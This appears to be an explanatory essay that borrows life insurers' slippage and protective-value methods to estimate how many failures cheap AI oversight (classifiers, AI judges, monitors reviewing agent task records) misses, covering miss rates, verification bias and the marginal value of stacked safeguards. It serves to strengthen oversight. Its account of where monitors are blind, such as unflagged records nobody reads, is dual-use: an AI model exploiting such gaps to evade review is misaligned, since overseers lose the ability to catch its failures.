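# Measuring what safety is lost when expensive oversight is replaced by cheap proxies

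## What is lost when a cheap check replaces a costly one

An organisation that replaces an expensive check with a cheaper one usually lets through some cases that the expensive check would have stopped. When life insurers approve applicants without the customary medical exam and blood test, they expect somewhat more deaths among the people they insure. They call this increase "mortality slippage" and try to estimate it. AI developers increasingly use software instead of experts to review what an AI system has done and decide whether it was acceptable, but they often have no estimate of how many bad cases the software misses.

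The *costly check* is the expensive review, such as an expert's reading or a medical exam. The *cheap check* is the automated or indirect test that replaces it. It might be a classifier (a model trained to sort cases into acceptable and unacceptable), an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's work), a suite of software tests or, in insurance, a search of the applicant's prescription history.

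### Why human review gives way

The main reason for the replacement is the volume of work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, the number of proposed code changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share read by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human review was also thinner, with reviewers leaving written comments on about 21% of changes, down from about 39%.

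Other workplaces report the same difficulty. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up. They also mention a firm, StrongDM, whose instructions to its coding agents forbid human review of the code. In medicine, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* gives the same reason for the turn to AI judges: expert review is still the reference standard but doesn't scale to the volume of output.

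After the shift, engineers reverted a slightly smaller share of changes, and He and colleagues saw no sudden drop in quality. They acknowledge that this is only modest reassurance, because an unnoticed defect doesn't lead to a revert.

The usual argument for replacing a costly check with a cheap one is that the cheap one agrees with humans. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes how researchers collect expert ratings on a convenient sample, compare them with the AI judge's ratings, and let the judge work alone if agreement clears some threshold. Kim objects that researchers seldom justify the size of the sample, and that agreement can vary widely with what the judge is rating. In one study Kim cites, agreement between experts and AI on 21 aspects of empathic communication ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Even if the sample were large and agreement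 uniformly high, the developer still wouldn't know how many failures now get through.

### How life insurers came to waive the exam

A life insurer pays out when a customer dies, so before it sells a policy it wants to know how likely that is. Underwriters sort applicants into risk classes. The healthiest get a "preferred" rate, most others get a standard one, some pay extra, and the underwriter declines the rest. *Full underwriting* includes a physical exam with blood and urine tests. The process can take up to a few months, according to *Accelerated Underwriting*, a background page from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators.

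Insurers found that the exam and the wait put buyers off. *Accelerated underwriting* waives the exam and the fluid tests for applicants who look low-risk on other data, such as prescription histories, driving records and credit reports. Insurers often use a predictive model to sort applicants. A decision then takes hours. Applicants with too little data go back to the full process. *Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024) dates the first such programmes to 2012 and most to 2017 or 2018. *Insurers Seek Growth Through Accelerated Underwriting* (InsuranceNewsNet) reports a survey by the trade body LIMRA, which found that three in four life insurers in the US and Canada had some type of automated or accelerated programme.

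Insurers acknowledge that they lose something by using less evidence. *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* (Hu and Kocisak, 2026) assumes some slippage and asks whether the insurer gets enough in return, in extra sales or saved expense. This question builds on the older practice of studying a test's *protective value*, the expected loss that the test prevents, which insurers compare with the test's cost.

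Insurers find out what the cheap check misses by running the costly one on some of the applicants who could have skipped it. In a *random holdout*, the insurer randomly selects some applicants who qualify for the fast route and puts them through full underwriting before deciding. In a *post-issue audit*, it approves the policy first and then obtains further evidence, usually the applicant's medical records.

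### The four possible outcomes

If both checks judge the same cases, those cases form a *paired sample*, and each case falls into one of four cells.

| | Costly check fails the case | Costly check passes the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap check flags it** | Caught failure (*a*) | False alarm (*b*) |
| **Cheap check passes it** | Missed failure (*c*) | Correct pass (*d*) |

A *missed failure* is a case that the cheap check passes and the costly check would have failed. There are two natural ways to turn the count of missed failures into a rate:

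- The *miss rate* is *c* / (*a* + *c*). Of all cases the costly check would fail, it is the share that the cheap check passes.
- The *residual failure rate* is *c* / (*c* + *d*). Of all cases the cheap check passes, it is the share that the costly check would fail.

It is easy to confuse these, and they can point in opposite directions. The miss rate measures how leaky the cheap check is. The residual failure rate measures how many bad cases sit in the approved pile, which depends heavily on how many there were to begin with. If failures are rare, a very leaky check still leaves a pile that is almost entirely fine. (Medical statisticians use the complements: sensitivity is one minus the miss rate, and negative predictive value is one minus the residual failure rate.)

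In software testing, much of the work that passes the cheap check fails the costly one. The evaluation group METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the automated tests of a well-known coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches, for reasons ranging from untidy style to failure to fix the bug. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they approved only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so the rejection rate may not hold for current agents. Measuring a cheap check against a costly one also treats the costly check's verdict as the truth, but human reviewers make mistakes too, as the 68% suggests.

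A hypothetical developer's agents produce 1,000,000 task records a month, each a full log of what an agent did on one job. Specialists used to read every record at $5 each, or $5 million a month. Now a classifier screens the records first, and the specialists read only those it flags. In a typical month it flags 20,000 records, which cost $100,000 to read. The specialists confirm 2,000 of these as failures and clear the other 18,000. They do not read the remaining 980,000 records.

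In the terms of the table, the developer knows *a* (2,000) and *b* (18,000). It knows that *c* and *d* add up to 980,000. It doesn't know *c*, and however carefully the specialists study the flagged records, they won't find it there. Here is what three possible values of *c* would imply:

| Missed failures among the 980,000 | Miss rate | Residual failure rate | Agreement with specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
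| 500 | 20% | 0.05% | 98.15% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0.20% | 98.00% |
| 22,000 | 92% | 2.24% | 96.00% |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of missed failures grows 44-fold, while agreement falls by about two percentage points. The classifier in the bottom row misses eleven of every twelve failures, but a developer who heard only that it had "96% agreement with expert reviewers" would probably be pleased.

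### Why high agreement can go with a high miss rate

Agreement is the share of all cases on which the two checks give the same verdict, (*a* + *d*) divided by the total. What is left over, the disagreement, has two parts:

disagreement = (share of cases that are failures × miss rate) + (share that are fine × false-alarm rate)

In this sum, the miss rate is multiplied by the share of records that are failures. If 1% of records are failures, missing all of them lowers agreement by only one percentage point, so a classifier that passes every record without examining it would score 99%.

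When failures are common, a decent test can have the same agreement figure. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example in which 51 of 220 patients have the condition. The new test catches 44 of them, misses 7 and raises one false alarm. Agreement is 212 out of 220, or 96%, the same as in the bottom row above, but the miss rate is 14% rather than 92%. Yet 4% of the patients the test clears (7 of 175) have the condition, compared with 2.24% of approved cases in the bottom row that are failures, because failures are much rarer there.

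For this reason, the FDA discourages reporting overall agreement on its own. It also objects to Cohen's kappa, a popular statistic that corrects agreement for chance. Kappa for the bottom row is about 0.07, which is low enough to cause concern. But kappa combines missed failures with false alarms, so a check can score badly even if it misses no failures.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of clinical language models, compared its main AI judge with clinicians on 120 responses. The judge called 44% of them unsafe and the clinicians only 6.7%, or eight responses. These figures imply low agreement, a little over 60% with a kappa of about 0.17, but the judge had flagged all eight responses that the clinicians considered unsafe. Eight cases are too few to establish a low miss rate, because a judge that misses one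 failure in five would still catch all eight about one time in six. The researchers recognised that the sample was too small and built a separate set with more unsafe responses to estimate how many the judge missed.

An AI judge can also agree with a human on most labels and still miss the serious cases. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) had an AI judge grade 54 model outputs and compared its labels with his own. Exact agreement ranged from 67% to 98% depending on the type of label, but it was zero on the outputs he had labelled as safety risks. The pilot was tiny and used one person's provisional labels, so the zero should carry little weight as an estimate. From the arithmetic alone, though, one would expect such a result when most of the labels in a sample are harmless.

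In a larger example, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compared AI judges with clinicians in rating chatbots' replies to people who might be suicidal. Clinicians had agreed that 106 of the rated items showed high potential for harm. The weakest judge caught 82 of them and the strongest 90, for miss rates of 23% and 15%. The study also paired one judge's ratings with those of individual clinicians, and that judge, GPT-4o, underestimated risk in 4.5% of the 1,350 pairings. On its own, the 4.5% would make the judge look much more reliable, because the denominator includes all the replies that were never dangerous.

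A check with a low overall miss rate can still miss every instance of one kind of failure. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) copied correct runs by AI agents in a simulated hospital records system and planted one clinical error in each copy. In 38 copies, the agent skipped a laboratory test that should have come before an order. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38. AI judges that saw only the agent's final answer did no better than chance on this kind of error, since the answer was the same with or without the test, and they also flagged 56% of the correct runs. When the same models could see the agent's actions and the data the records system returned, they flagged the faulty copies about 80 percentage points more often than the correct originals. A miss rate therefore depends on the evidence available to the check as well as on the check itself, and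 a developer who trims the logs to save money may change the miss rate without noticing.

### From missed failures to slippage

Missed failures can differ greatly in how much harm they do. One of METR's rejected patches might just be ugly, while another might break the program. *Slippage* is the added expected harm from using the cheap check instead of the costly one. In the simplest case, it is the number of missed failures multiplied by their average harm, assuming the costly check would have come in time to prevent that harm.

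Insurers compute slippage from a table much like the one above, with a row and a column for each risk class. Hu and Pickett (2026) describe the common method in *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates*. Each class has a relative mortality, with the standard non-smoking class at 1 and a somewhat riskier class at, say, 1.5. The insurer adds up the relative mortality of the accepted applicants twice, first using the classes full underwriting would have assigned and then using the classes the new process did assign. The first sum stands for the deaths that will actually happen, and the second for the deaths the insurer has priced in. If the first sum is 110% of the second, slippage is 10%.

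Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fast route accepts 1,000 people at a relative mortality of 1. Full underwriting would have agreed with that assessment for 970 of them and declined the other 30, whose true relative mortality is 5. Expected mortality is 1,000 units and actual mortality is 970 + 150 = 1,120, so slippage is 12%, all from the 3% who would have been declined. Hu and Pickett find that such missed declines are typically the largest contributor to slippage.

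Seeman and Herzog, who work for the reinsurer Munich Re, pooled random holdouts and post-issue audits covering more than 33,000 people in 30 accelerated programmes. In 81% of cases the closer check led to the same risk class as the fast decision, but estimated slippage was still 12% in the holdouts and 15% in the audits. These figures are estimates of future deaths from misclassification, not counts of actual deaths, because the programmes are young and have produced few claims.

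Sometimes a dollar figure is more useful than a percentage. Hu and Kocisak give the example of a 35-year-old man who buys $250,000 of cover for 20 years and gets the best rate when he should have had the standard one. The mistake adds $69 to the present value of expected claims. An error of the same relative size would cost far more for an older man with a bigger policy. An insurer that waives exams only to save money needs the dollar figure to see whether it is saving any.

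### How far the comparison with insurance goes

As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply slippage or protective-value methods to AI oversight. The nearest is probably *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), but it is about how insurers might cover the losses that AI agents cause. Applying the methods to oversight is an analogy that nobody has yet tested on a working oversight system. The terms correspond as follows.

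| Life insurance | AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Task record |
| Medical exam, blood and urine tests | Expert review of the record |
| Prescription history, driving record, predictive model | Classifier, AI judge or test suite |
| Applicant approved by the fast route whom full underwriting would decline | Record passed by the classifier that a specialist would fail |
| Random holdout | Passed record that a specialist also reads before the result takes effect |
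| Post-issue audit | Passed record that a specialist reads afterwards |
| Relative mortality of a risk class | Severity weight: how much harm one kind of missed failure does relative to another |
| Death, and the claim that follows | Harm, if anyone notices it |

Most rows hold up reasonably well. The arithmetic of the four cells is the same whether the cases are people or log files. But some differences matter. An insurer that expects 12% slippage can raise its premiums to cover it, whereas a developer has no obvious way to charge for harm to strangers. Errors in AI records are also likely to cluster. One applicant who conceals a heart condition has little bearing on the next applicant, but a million records may all come from copies of one model, and a weakness the classifier can't detect could recur in thousands of them in the same month.

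The match is weakest in the last row, because insurers eventually observe deaths, while many AI failures are never noticed. An insurer can match each claim to a policy and to how that policy was underwritten, so after enough years the claims will show whether the slippage estimate was accurate. When an agent skips a laboratory test, the order may happen to be right, and no harm follows. If the order is wrong, the patient may get worse weeks later, and staff may well attribute the decline to the illness. The software company that He and colleagues studied could count reverts, but not the defects still in its code. The invented developer therefore can't rely on later failures to correct its slippage estimate. To learn what its classifier misses, it has to pay specialists to read some of the 980,000 records that the classifier passed.

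## Valuing a check before dropping it

A costly check's value is cheapest to measure while the check still runs on every case. When its specialists were reading all 1,000,000 records a month, the developer could have run the classifier alongside them and counted the failures that only the specialists caught, at almost no extra cost. Now each specialist verdict costs $5. Life insurers try to do this counting, in a protective value study, before they drop a test or raise the policy size at which they require it. They still use such studies. Manulife's *Our underwriting journey* (2025) mentions one in a notice that the insurer no longer routinely orders driving records.

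*The Tele-Underwriting Process And Protective Value Study* (Kang, 2009) gives an example. An insurer buys blood tests for 1,000 applicants at $30 each. Five tests come back positive, and acting on those five saves $60,000 in expected claims. The insurer saves two dollars for every dollar it spends on testing, even though the other 995 tests change nothing.

The $60,000 is the hard figure to estimate, because nobody observes the claims that a check prevented. Reitano (1982), in *Mortality Cost Valuation of Underwriting Requirements*, sets out two ways to estimate it and works out when they give the same answer.

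### Looking back at the people who got in

The retrospective method compares two groups of customers whom the insurer accepted at the standard rate. One group only filled in a medical history questionnaire, and the other also had a medical exam. For each group the insurer calculates *M*, the expected cost of deaths per $1,000 of cover in today's money:

*M* = sum over all policy years of (amount at risk × discount factor × chance the policy is still in force × chance of death that year)

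The amount at risk is the payout minus whatever the insurer has already set aside for that policy. The value of the exam is then the difference between the two groups:

value of exam = *M*(history only) − *M*(exam)

If death claims cost $9.00 per $1,000 of cover in the questionnaire group and $8.60 in the examined group (invented figures), the exam saves 40 cents per $1,000 of cover.

This comparison has the great merit of using real deaths, but the groups differ in more than the exam. Insurers require exams for large policies, whose buyers tend to be richer and to live longer anyway. These buyers also face more of the other tests. Both facts make the exam look better than it is. Sorting is also a problem, because if a questionnaire answer worries the underwriter, who then orders an exam and accepts the applicant, the insurer's statistics usually count that person in the examined group.

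The method is also slow. Deaths in the tenth year of a policy reflect the rules the insurer applied ten years earlier. In a discussion printed in the Society of Actuaries' *Ordinary Insurance Problems* (1961), Pearce Shepherd of Prudential complained that by the time a mortality study gave results, it would be too late to correct the rules. An AI developer that compared incident rates on reviewed and unreviewed work would have similar problems, because it probably sends its riskiest jobs to reviewers and may replace the model before enough incidents have come in.

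### Counting the decisions a check changed

Reitano credits the prospective method to Charles Ormsby, who published it in 1963 as a way to value inspection reports, investigators' accounts of an applicant's habits and circumstances. Several actuaries in the 1961 discussion had already described studies of much the same kind.

The insurer goes through a sample of applications one by one and picks out the *effect cases*, those in which the check changed the outcome. Two quantities matter:

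- *r* is the probability that an application becomes an effect case.
- *K* is the extra expected cost of deaths, per $1,000 of cover, if the insurer had accepted that applicant at the standard rate. The formula resembles the one for *M*, with the chance of death replaced by the amount by which this person's chance exceeds the standard.

Multiplying them gives *K* × *r*, the average saving per $1,000 of cover applied for. To compare an exam with a questionnaire, the insurer calculates this saving for each and subtracts. Suppose the exam changes 5% of decisions and each changed decision saves $12 per $1,000, while the questionnaire alone changes 2% and each saves $10. The exam is then worth $0.60 per $1,000 and the questionnaire $0.20, a difference of $0.40.

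It is no accident that this matches the retrospective figure. Take one group of applicants and imagine underwriting it both ways. However the insurer sorts them, the same people will die at the same times, so the total expected cost is fixed. That total equals the standard cost for everybody plus the extra cost of the effect cases:

*M*(history) + *K* × *r*(history) = *M*(exam) + *K* × *r*(exam)

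With the invented figures, $9.00 + $0.20 and $8.60 + $0.60 both come to $9.20. Rearranging the equation gives

*M*(history) − *M*(exam) = *K* × *r*(exam) − *K* × *r*(history)

Both methods estimate the cost of the high-risk applicants whom the exam would catch but the questionnaire misses. The retrospective method looks for them among the people the insurer accepted, while the prospective method looks among those it turned away or charged more.

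The equality holds only under ideal conditions. The same applicants have to go through both processes, and the insurer has to know the mortality of every group, including the people it declined, for whom it has no death records. *K* therefore rests partly on judgement. In the 1961 discussion, Donald Van Keuren of Metropolitan said that some of his company's estimates had good statistics behind them, such as those for a definite medical history, while others had almost none, such as those for an applicant whom an inspector had reported for reckless driving.

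Applicants who know the exam threshold may also change what they apply for, which can make the exam look less valuable than it is. *K* × *r* counts every impairment the insurer discovers as money saved, but, as Reitano admits, customers who are told to pay more are less likely to buy, and the insurer collects no premium from those who don't.

The prospective method looks much better than the other for AI records. Specialists can read records that the classifier has already judged, so the developer can put the same cases through both processes and measure *r* fairly easily. *K*, the harm a failure would have done if nobody had stopped it, is harder for the developer to estimate than for the insurer, which at least has mortality tables.

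### The break-even policy size

An exam costs about the same for a small policy as for a large one, but the claims it prevents grow with the size of the policy. Below some size, then, the exam costs more than it saves. For a policy of *A* thousand dollars, the insurer's average return on each route is

exam: *A* × *K* × *r*(exam) − cost of exam

questionnaire: *A* × *K* × *r*(history) − cost of questionnaire

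Setting the two equal and solving for *A* gives

*A* = (difference in cost) / (difference in *K* × *r*)

If the exam route costs $100 more and saves an extra $0.40 per $1,000, *A* is 100 / 0.40 = 250, or a policy of $250,000. The insurer would spend that $100 to save $40 on a $100,000 policy and $400 on a $1 million policy.

The $100 is realistic. Innes and Dalton's *EHR Retro Study* assumes that the laboratory tests and doctor's statement used in full underwriting cost $175 and that the data used in an ordinary accelerated programme cost $86, a difference of $89.

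Reitano gives a second version of the formula for an insurer that cares about cost per policy sold. If 80% of applicants on either route buy a policy, the extra $100 per applicant becomes $125 per sale, and the break-even size rises to $312,500. The exam route probably loses more buyers than the questionnaire does, which would raise the break-even size further.

The policy size at which an inspection breaks even depends heavily on the applicant's age. George Hogeman of Aetna told the 1961 meeting about a sample of 522 inspected applications. An ordinary inspection report cost $3.16, and he calculated that it paid for itself on policies above $3,160 for applicants aged 16 to 20, above $1,100 for those aged 26 to 30, and above $50 for those in their early sixties. The threshold was lower for older applicants because inspection changed their ratings more often and each change was worth more.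 The exact figures are uncertain because the sample was small and he smoothed the results by age, but a single threshold for all ages would clearly have wasted money.

The threshold also rises with the price of the check. At a 1977 meeting of the Society of Actuaries, Robert Wood of the Equitable reported that a medical exam had cost his company $10 in 1965 and now cost $22.50. If the exam prevented the same claims as before and the questionnaire cost next to nothing, the break-even policy size had more than doubled.

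An insurer that changes its threshold based on the formula also assumes that *K* and *r*, which it measured under the old threshold, will stay the same. Reitano calls this "somewhat dangerous". One reason is that large policies come with more of the other tests, leaving fewer problems for the exam to detect.

### What the other checks would have caught

A check that catches many failures adds little value if other checks would catch the same ones. Reitano therefore distinguishes the value an exam would have if the insurer used no other tools (its "absolute differential") from the value it adds when all the other tools stay in place (its "marginal differential"). An insurer deciding whether to drop the exam needs the marginal figure.

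*System and method for evaluating underwriting requirements* (Hoffman, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2005), a patent application, works through a simplified example with two checks, a blood test and a driving record. The blood test identifies people at risk of heart disease. Its liver readings also identify some heavy drinkers, which prevents the insurer from covering some people who will die in car accidents. But most of those drinkers have a drink-driving offence, which the driving record would show. The figures below are invented and give deaths avoided per million applicants. The last two rows are calculated by subtraction from the rows above.

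| | Men aged 25 | Men aged 45 | Men aged 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test alone | 35 | 70 | 3,600 |
| Driving record alone | 75 | 50 | 250 |
| Both together | 83 | 102 | 3,760 |
| Lost by dropping the blood test | 8 | 52 | 3,510 |
| Lost by dropping the driving record | 48 | 32 | 160 |

For men of 45, the blood test alone avoids 70 deaths. An insurer that drops it but keeps the driving record loses only 52 of these, because the driving record also identifies the drinkers who account for the other 18. The gap is much wider for men of 25, for whom the blood test avoids 35 deaths on its own but only 8 more when added to the driving record.

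The marginal values of the two checks add up to less than the loss from dropping both. For men of 45, the marginal values are 52 for the blood test and 32 for the driving record, or 84 in all, but an insurer that dropped both would lose 102. Either check alone catches the remaining 18, so dropping the blood test raises the driving record's marginal value from 32 to 50. An insurer that has dropped one check therefore has to redo the study before it drops another.

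Studies find that checks often repeat what is already known. Health Watch (2006), an actuarial newsletter, published a study by the consulting firm Milliman of a service that tells insurers what an applicant disclosed on earlier applications. In 894 uses by one health insurer, the service returned information about the right person 265 times. The underwriting consultant judged that the insurer already knew the information in 189 of those cases. In the other 76, the information was new or partly new, and it changed the decision in 68. Where the information was only partly new, Milliman counted half the saving.

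Even after those deductions, it put the return at $43 to $51 for each dollar spent, mostly because the service cost only $2.42 a policy. Milliman warned that a few policies with very large savings pulled the average up. The company that sells the service commissioned the study, but crediting a check only for what it adds is still a sound method.

### Valuing one safeguard in a stack

AI developers usually run several safeguards at once, so they also need to know each check's marginal value, which is what it adds to the others. Suppose the agents in the running example produce 4,000 real failures a month and the classifier catches 2,000 of them. Specialists who read everything would catch all 4,000, if we take their verdict as the truth, so the stand-alone value of full reading is 4,000 failures caught. With the classifier in place, a developer that stops full reading misses only the other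 2,000. If a permissions system, which blocks agents from running certain commands, would have prevented the harm in 500 of those, the loss falls to 1,500. Full reading costs $4.9 million a month more than the classifier route, so those 1,500 failures would have to do about $3,300 of harm each, on average, for full reading to be worth the extra money.

The developer probably can't get these numbers from its ordinary logs. Safeguards usually run in sequence, so a case stopped by one never reaches the next. If the permissions system blocks a dangerous command, the specialist never sees the completed act, and the log records a catch only for the permissions system. Specialists who review last may therefore appear to catch very little, even though they would have caught most of what the earlier safeguards stopped. If the developer then loosened the permissions because the log showed that specialists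 added nothing, it would be removing a safeguard while still underestimating the specialists.

To measure the overlap, the developer has to run every safeguard on the same sample of cases, including those an earlier one would have stopped. In a test environment, the developer can let the agent continue and record each safeguard's verdict without enforcing it. Where that is impractical, Reitano suggests a cruder method, which is to calculate the check's value with and without the cases that another check also catches, and report the range.

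A check's value is most likely to be misjudged when another check catches mostly the same failures. If two AI judges built on the same underlying model each caught 2,000 failures a month, and 1,900 of these were the same, dropping either judge would let only 100 more failures go uncaught. A developer that considered dropping each one separately could reasonably conclude that neither was worth its cost, but dropping both would let all 2,100 go uncaught. A human reviewer who caught only 500 failures, all of which the judges missed, would have a quarter of a judge's stand-alone value but five times its marginal value.

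A developer could apply the idea of a break-even policy size, which leads an insurer to waive the exam on small policies and keep it on large ones. The developer could sort jobs by how much damage the agent could have done, let the classifier alone clear those in which the agent could only read files, and keep specialists on those in which it could move money or change a live system. Reitano's warning about large policies also applies here. High-stakes jobs probably have more safeguards already, so the developer should measure separately what specialists add on those jobs and not assume that they add as much as they do elsewhere.

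### How many cases a study needs

The prospective method learns only from effect cases, and these can be rare. At an effect rate of 5%, Reitano notes, an insurer has to go through about 2,000 applications to find 100. The same arithmetic at lower rates, priced at the developer's $5 a record, gives:

| Share of cases the check changes | Cases needed to find 100 | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | $10,000 |
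| 1% | 10,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | $500,000 |

One hundred is a modest target. A count of 100 carries a chance error of about 20% either way, at the usual 95% confidence level. That covers *r* alone. The total saving also depends on *K*, which Reitano calls "highly volatile" because it shifts with the mix of risk classes, policy sizes, policy types and sexes among the effect cases in the sample. For *n* effect cases, the relative standard error of the total saving is roughly

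√((1 + *s*²) / *n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the saving per effect case divided by its average. If all effect cases were alike, *s* would be 0, and 100 cases would give a standard error of 10%, which is the 20% either way just mentioned. If *s* is 2, which is quite possible when a few cases are very costly, the standard error is 22% and the range widens to about 45% either way. To get back to 20%, the insurer would need 500 effect cases, or 10,000 applications at a 5% effect rate.

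Hoffman and colleagues say that an insurer generally needs several thousand cases to draw significant conclusions, though smaller studies can still be useful. For small samples, Reitano advises estimating *K* and *r* separately. The insurer can then estimate *r* from its own applications and use a model of how effect cases usually divide among the risk classes to make its estimate of *K* more stable. A developer could do something similar with a larger record of past incidents, if it has one.

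Estimating a check's marginal value leaves fewer usable cases, because only those that no other check catches count. In the Milliman study, only 76 of 265 returns of information contained anything new. But a developer that does the study before the switch can collect the data with little extra work, because specialists are still reading every record. At an effect rate of 0.1%, one month of 1,000,000 records would yield about 1,000 effect cases.

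### Munich Re's study of electronic health records

Many protective value studies are far smaller than this. Munich Re's *Cost-benefit analysis* (2023) examined whether life insurers with accelerated programmes should buy applicants' electronic health records. The reinsurer obtained the records for 200 policies that one insurer had recently issued without an exam. Its underwriters reviewed the records in which the extracted data suggested a problem, and gave those applicants a new risk class. Munich Re then calculated the present value of expected death payouts over ten years under the old class and under the new one. The difference estimates how much the insurer would have saved if it had seen the records before issuing the policies.

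The records cost $11,000, or $55 each. The savings came to $32,777, about $164 a case, which left a net benefit of $109 a case. Munich Re concluded that the records were worth the money.

Eight of the 200 cases produced 55% of the savings. The insurer had accepted these eight people at standard rates or better but, based on their records, should have charged them extra. Without them, the savings would have been about $14,750, only a little more than the records cost. None of the 200 turned out to be someone the insurer should have declined, although post-issue audits typically find about 2%.

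Munich Re tested how much this mattered by redoing the calculation as if four more of the applicants should have been declined. In Munich Re's *Electronic Health Records podcast*, one of its actuaries gives the result as $125,000, nearly four times the original figure. Each of the four added roughly $23,000 because Munich Re had assumed that declined applicants die at five times the standard rate. A second sample, of fewer than 100 cases from a different insurer, did contain many people who should have been declined, and the net benefit was more than $800 a case.

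A 200-case study can therefore support the claim that the records save more than they cost, but it gives only a rough idea of how much they save. Even the first claim depends on which costs are counted, and Munich Re left out the time its underwriters spent reading the records. Innes and Dalton put a full underwriting review at $75. At that price for all 200 cases, the total cost would be $26,000, still below the $32,777 saving. But for insurers whose other tools already supply more of the same information, Munich Re credited the records with only three-quarters of that saving, about $25,000, which is slightly less than the total cost. The real reading cost was surely lower, since the underwriters didn't read every record closely. Munich Re also had an interest in the result because it owned Clareto, the company that supplied the records.

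Munich Re has since published larger studies with higher figures. One paper in its *EHR Retro Study* series covers 525 accelerated cases from several insurers and estimates that the record saves $971 a policy and costs $55. Part of the increase comes from valuing everything on a typical policy of $500,000 for a 45-year-old. Another part probably comes from how Munich Re compared the groups. It compared the average expected mortality of all cases that underwriters could decide without the record with the average for all cases they could decide with it. The second average includes 102 cases that underwriters couldn't decide before, and these people had about twice the standard mortality. Without the record, the insurer would have asked for more evidence rather than approve them at a low rate, so counting their high mortality as a saving credits the record with preventing approvals that would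 not have happened.

A companion study, also titled *EHR Retro Study*, has the same problem. Of these studies, it comes closest to a straight swap of one check for another. Underwriters judged 350 applications twice, once with an exam and laboratory tests and once with the health record instead. Munich Re reports that the records gave 8% higher expected mortality, a saving of $304 a policy, and that they cost $55, compared with $75 for the exam and tests. However, on the 217 applications that underwriters could decide with either check, the record led to the harsher decision in 34 cases and the exam and tests in 30. An insurer that looked only at the averages would see a small gain from the swap and overlook the 30 applicants whom underwriters judged more harshly with the exam and tests.

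## Collecting cases judged by both checks

The developer's specialists now read only flagged records, so every failure they find is one the classifier caught. A miss rate calculated from their verdicts would be zero, no matter how many failures the 980,000 passed records contain. OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents has a similar gap. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, people see only the interactions that the monitor flags as suspicious, which OpenAI defends as a way to limit human review.

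This is an extreme case of *verification bias*, the error that occurs when a case's result on the proxy affects its chance of getting full oversight. Alonzo (2014) gives a milder example in *Verification Bias*. Of 1,000 people, 100 have a disease, and a screening test catches 80 of them. Doctors then run the definitive test on everyone who screened positive but on only a tenth of those who screened negative. They find 80 cases in the first group and 2 in the second. The screening test seems to have missed 2 of 82 cases, or about 2%, but it actually missed 20 of 100.

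### The Begg and Greenes correction

The standard remedy, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, is to scale each group back up to its full size before calculating the miss rate:

missed failures = all passed cases × share of the checked passed cases that fail

caught failures = all flagged cases × share of the checked flagged cases that fail

miss rate = missed failures / (missed failures + caught failures)

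In Alonzo's example, doctors checked 83 of the 830 people who screened negative and found 2 cases, so the estimate is 830 × 2/83 = 20 missed cases. Adding the 80 caught cases gives a total of 100, so the estimated miss rate is 20%.

Suppose the developer's specialists read 4,900 of the passed records, chosen at random, for $24,500, and find 10 failures. Scaling up to all 980,000 passed records gives 980,000 × 10/4,900 = 2,000 missed failures. The specialists also confirmed 2,000 failures among the flagged records, so the miss rate is 2,000 out of 4,000, or 50%. Pooling the records the specialists read without scaling would give 10 out of 2,010, or 0.5%. The residual failure rate is 10 out of 4,900, or 0.2%, and needs no scaling because it concerns only the passed records.

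*TensorBound* (2026), a study of a type of bug in AI software, used the same arithmetic to test its initial filter. Reviewers had confirmed 264 genuine bug reports among the records that the filter kept. They then read 600 of the discarded records and found 4 more. Scaling up to all the discarded records gives about 45 missed reports, a miss rate of about 15%. The range around that rate is wide, from 5% to 30%, because the estimate is based on only four missed reports.

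Researchers often spend most of their effort on the flagged cases. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 1.5 million user messages for hostility towards chatbots. They collected more than 700 labels on flagged messages but examined only 29 messages that neither of their two detectors had flagged, and 4 of those were misses. If the 29 were a fair sample, the detectors missed between 78,000 and 436,000 hostile messages, compared with about 74,000 messages that they flagged in total.

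### What the correction assumes

The correction works only if, among cases with the same cheap verdict, those that got the costly check fail as often as those that didn't. (Statisticians call the unknown verdicts "missing at random".) This is often doubtful in medicine, because doctors choose whom to test. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) works through data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 of whom then had the definitive test. The scan's estimated miss rate is 2.5% without correction, 18% with a correction that makes this assumption, and 29% under a model in which the doctors' choice could also depend on the disease itself. The ranges around the two corrected figures overlap, but the estimate still depends heavily on what one assumes about how the doctors chose.

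We can drop the assumption, but the answer becomes much less precise. Alonzo describes a study of 487 patients with chest pain, of whom 78 had the definitive test. The cheaper test's miss rate was 26% before correction and 76% after. If we assume nothing about the other 409 patients, the miss rate could be anywhere from 17% to 90%.

The residual failure rate becomes biased too if doctors also use other information about patients to decide which ones to verify, as *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out. The same would happen to a developer whose specialists read passed records only when a user complained. But the developer can choose at random which passed records the specialists read, which doctors usually can't do. The choice then doesn't depend on other information about the records, so the assumption holds.

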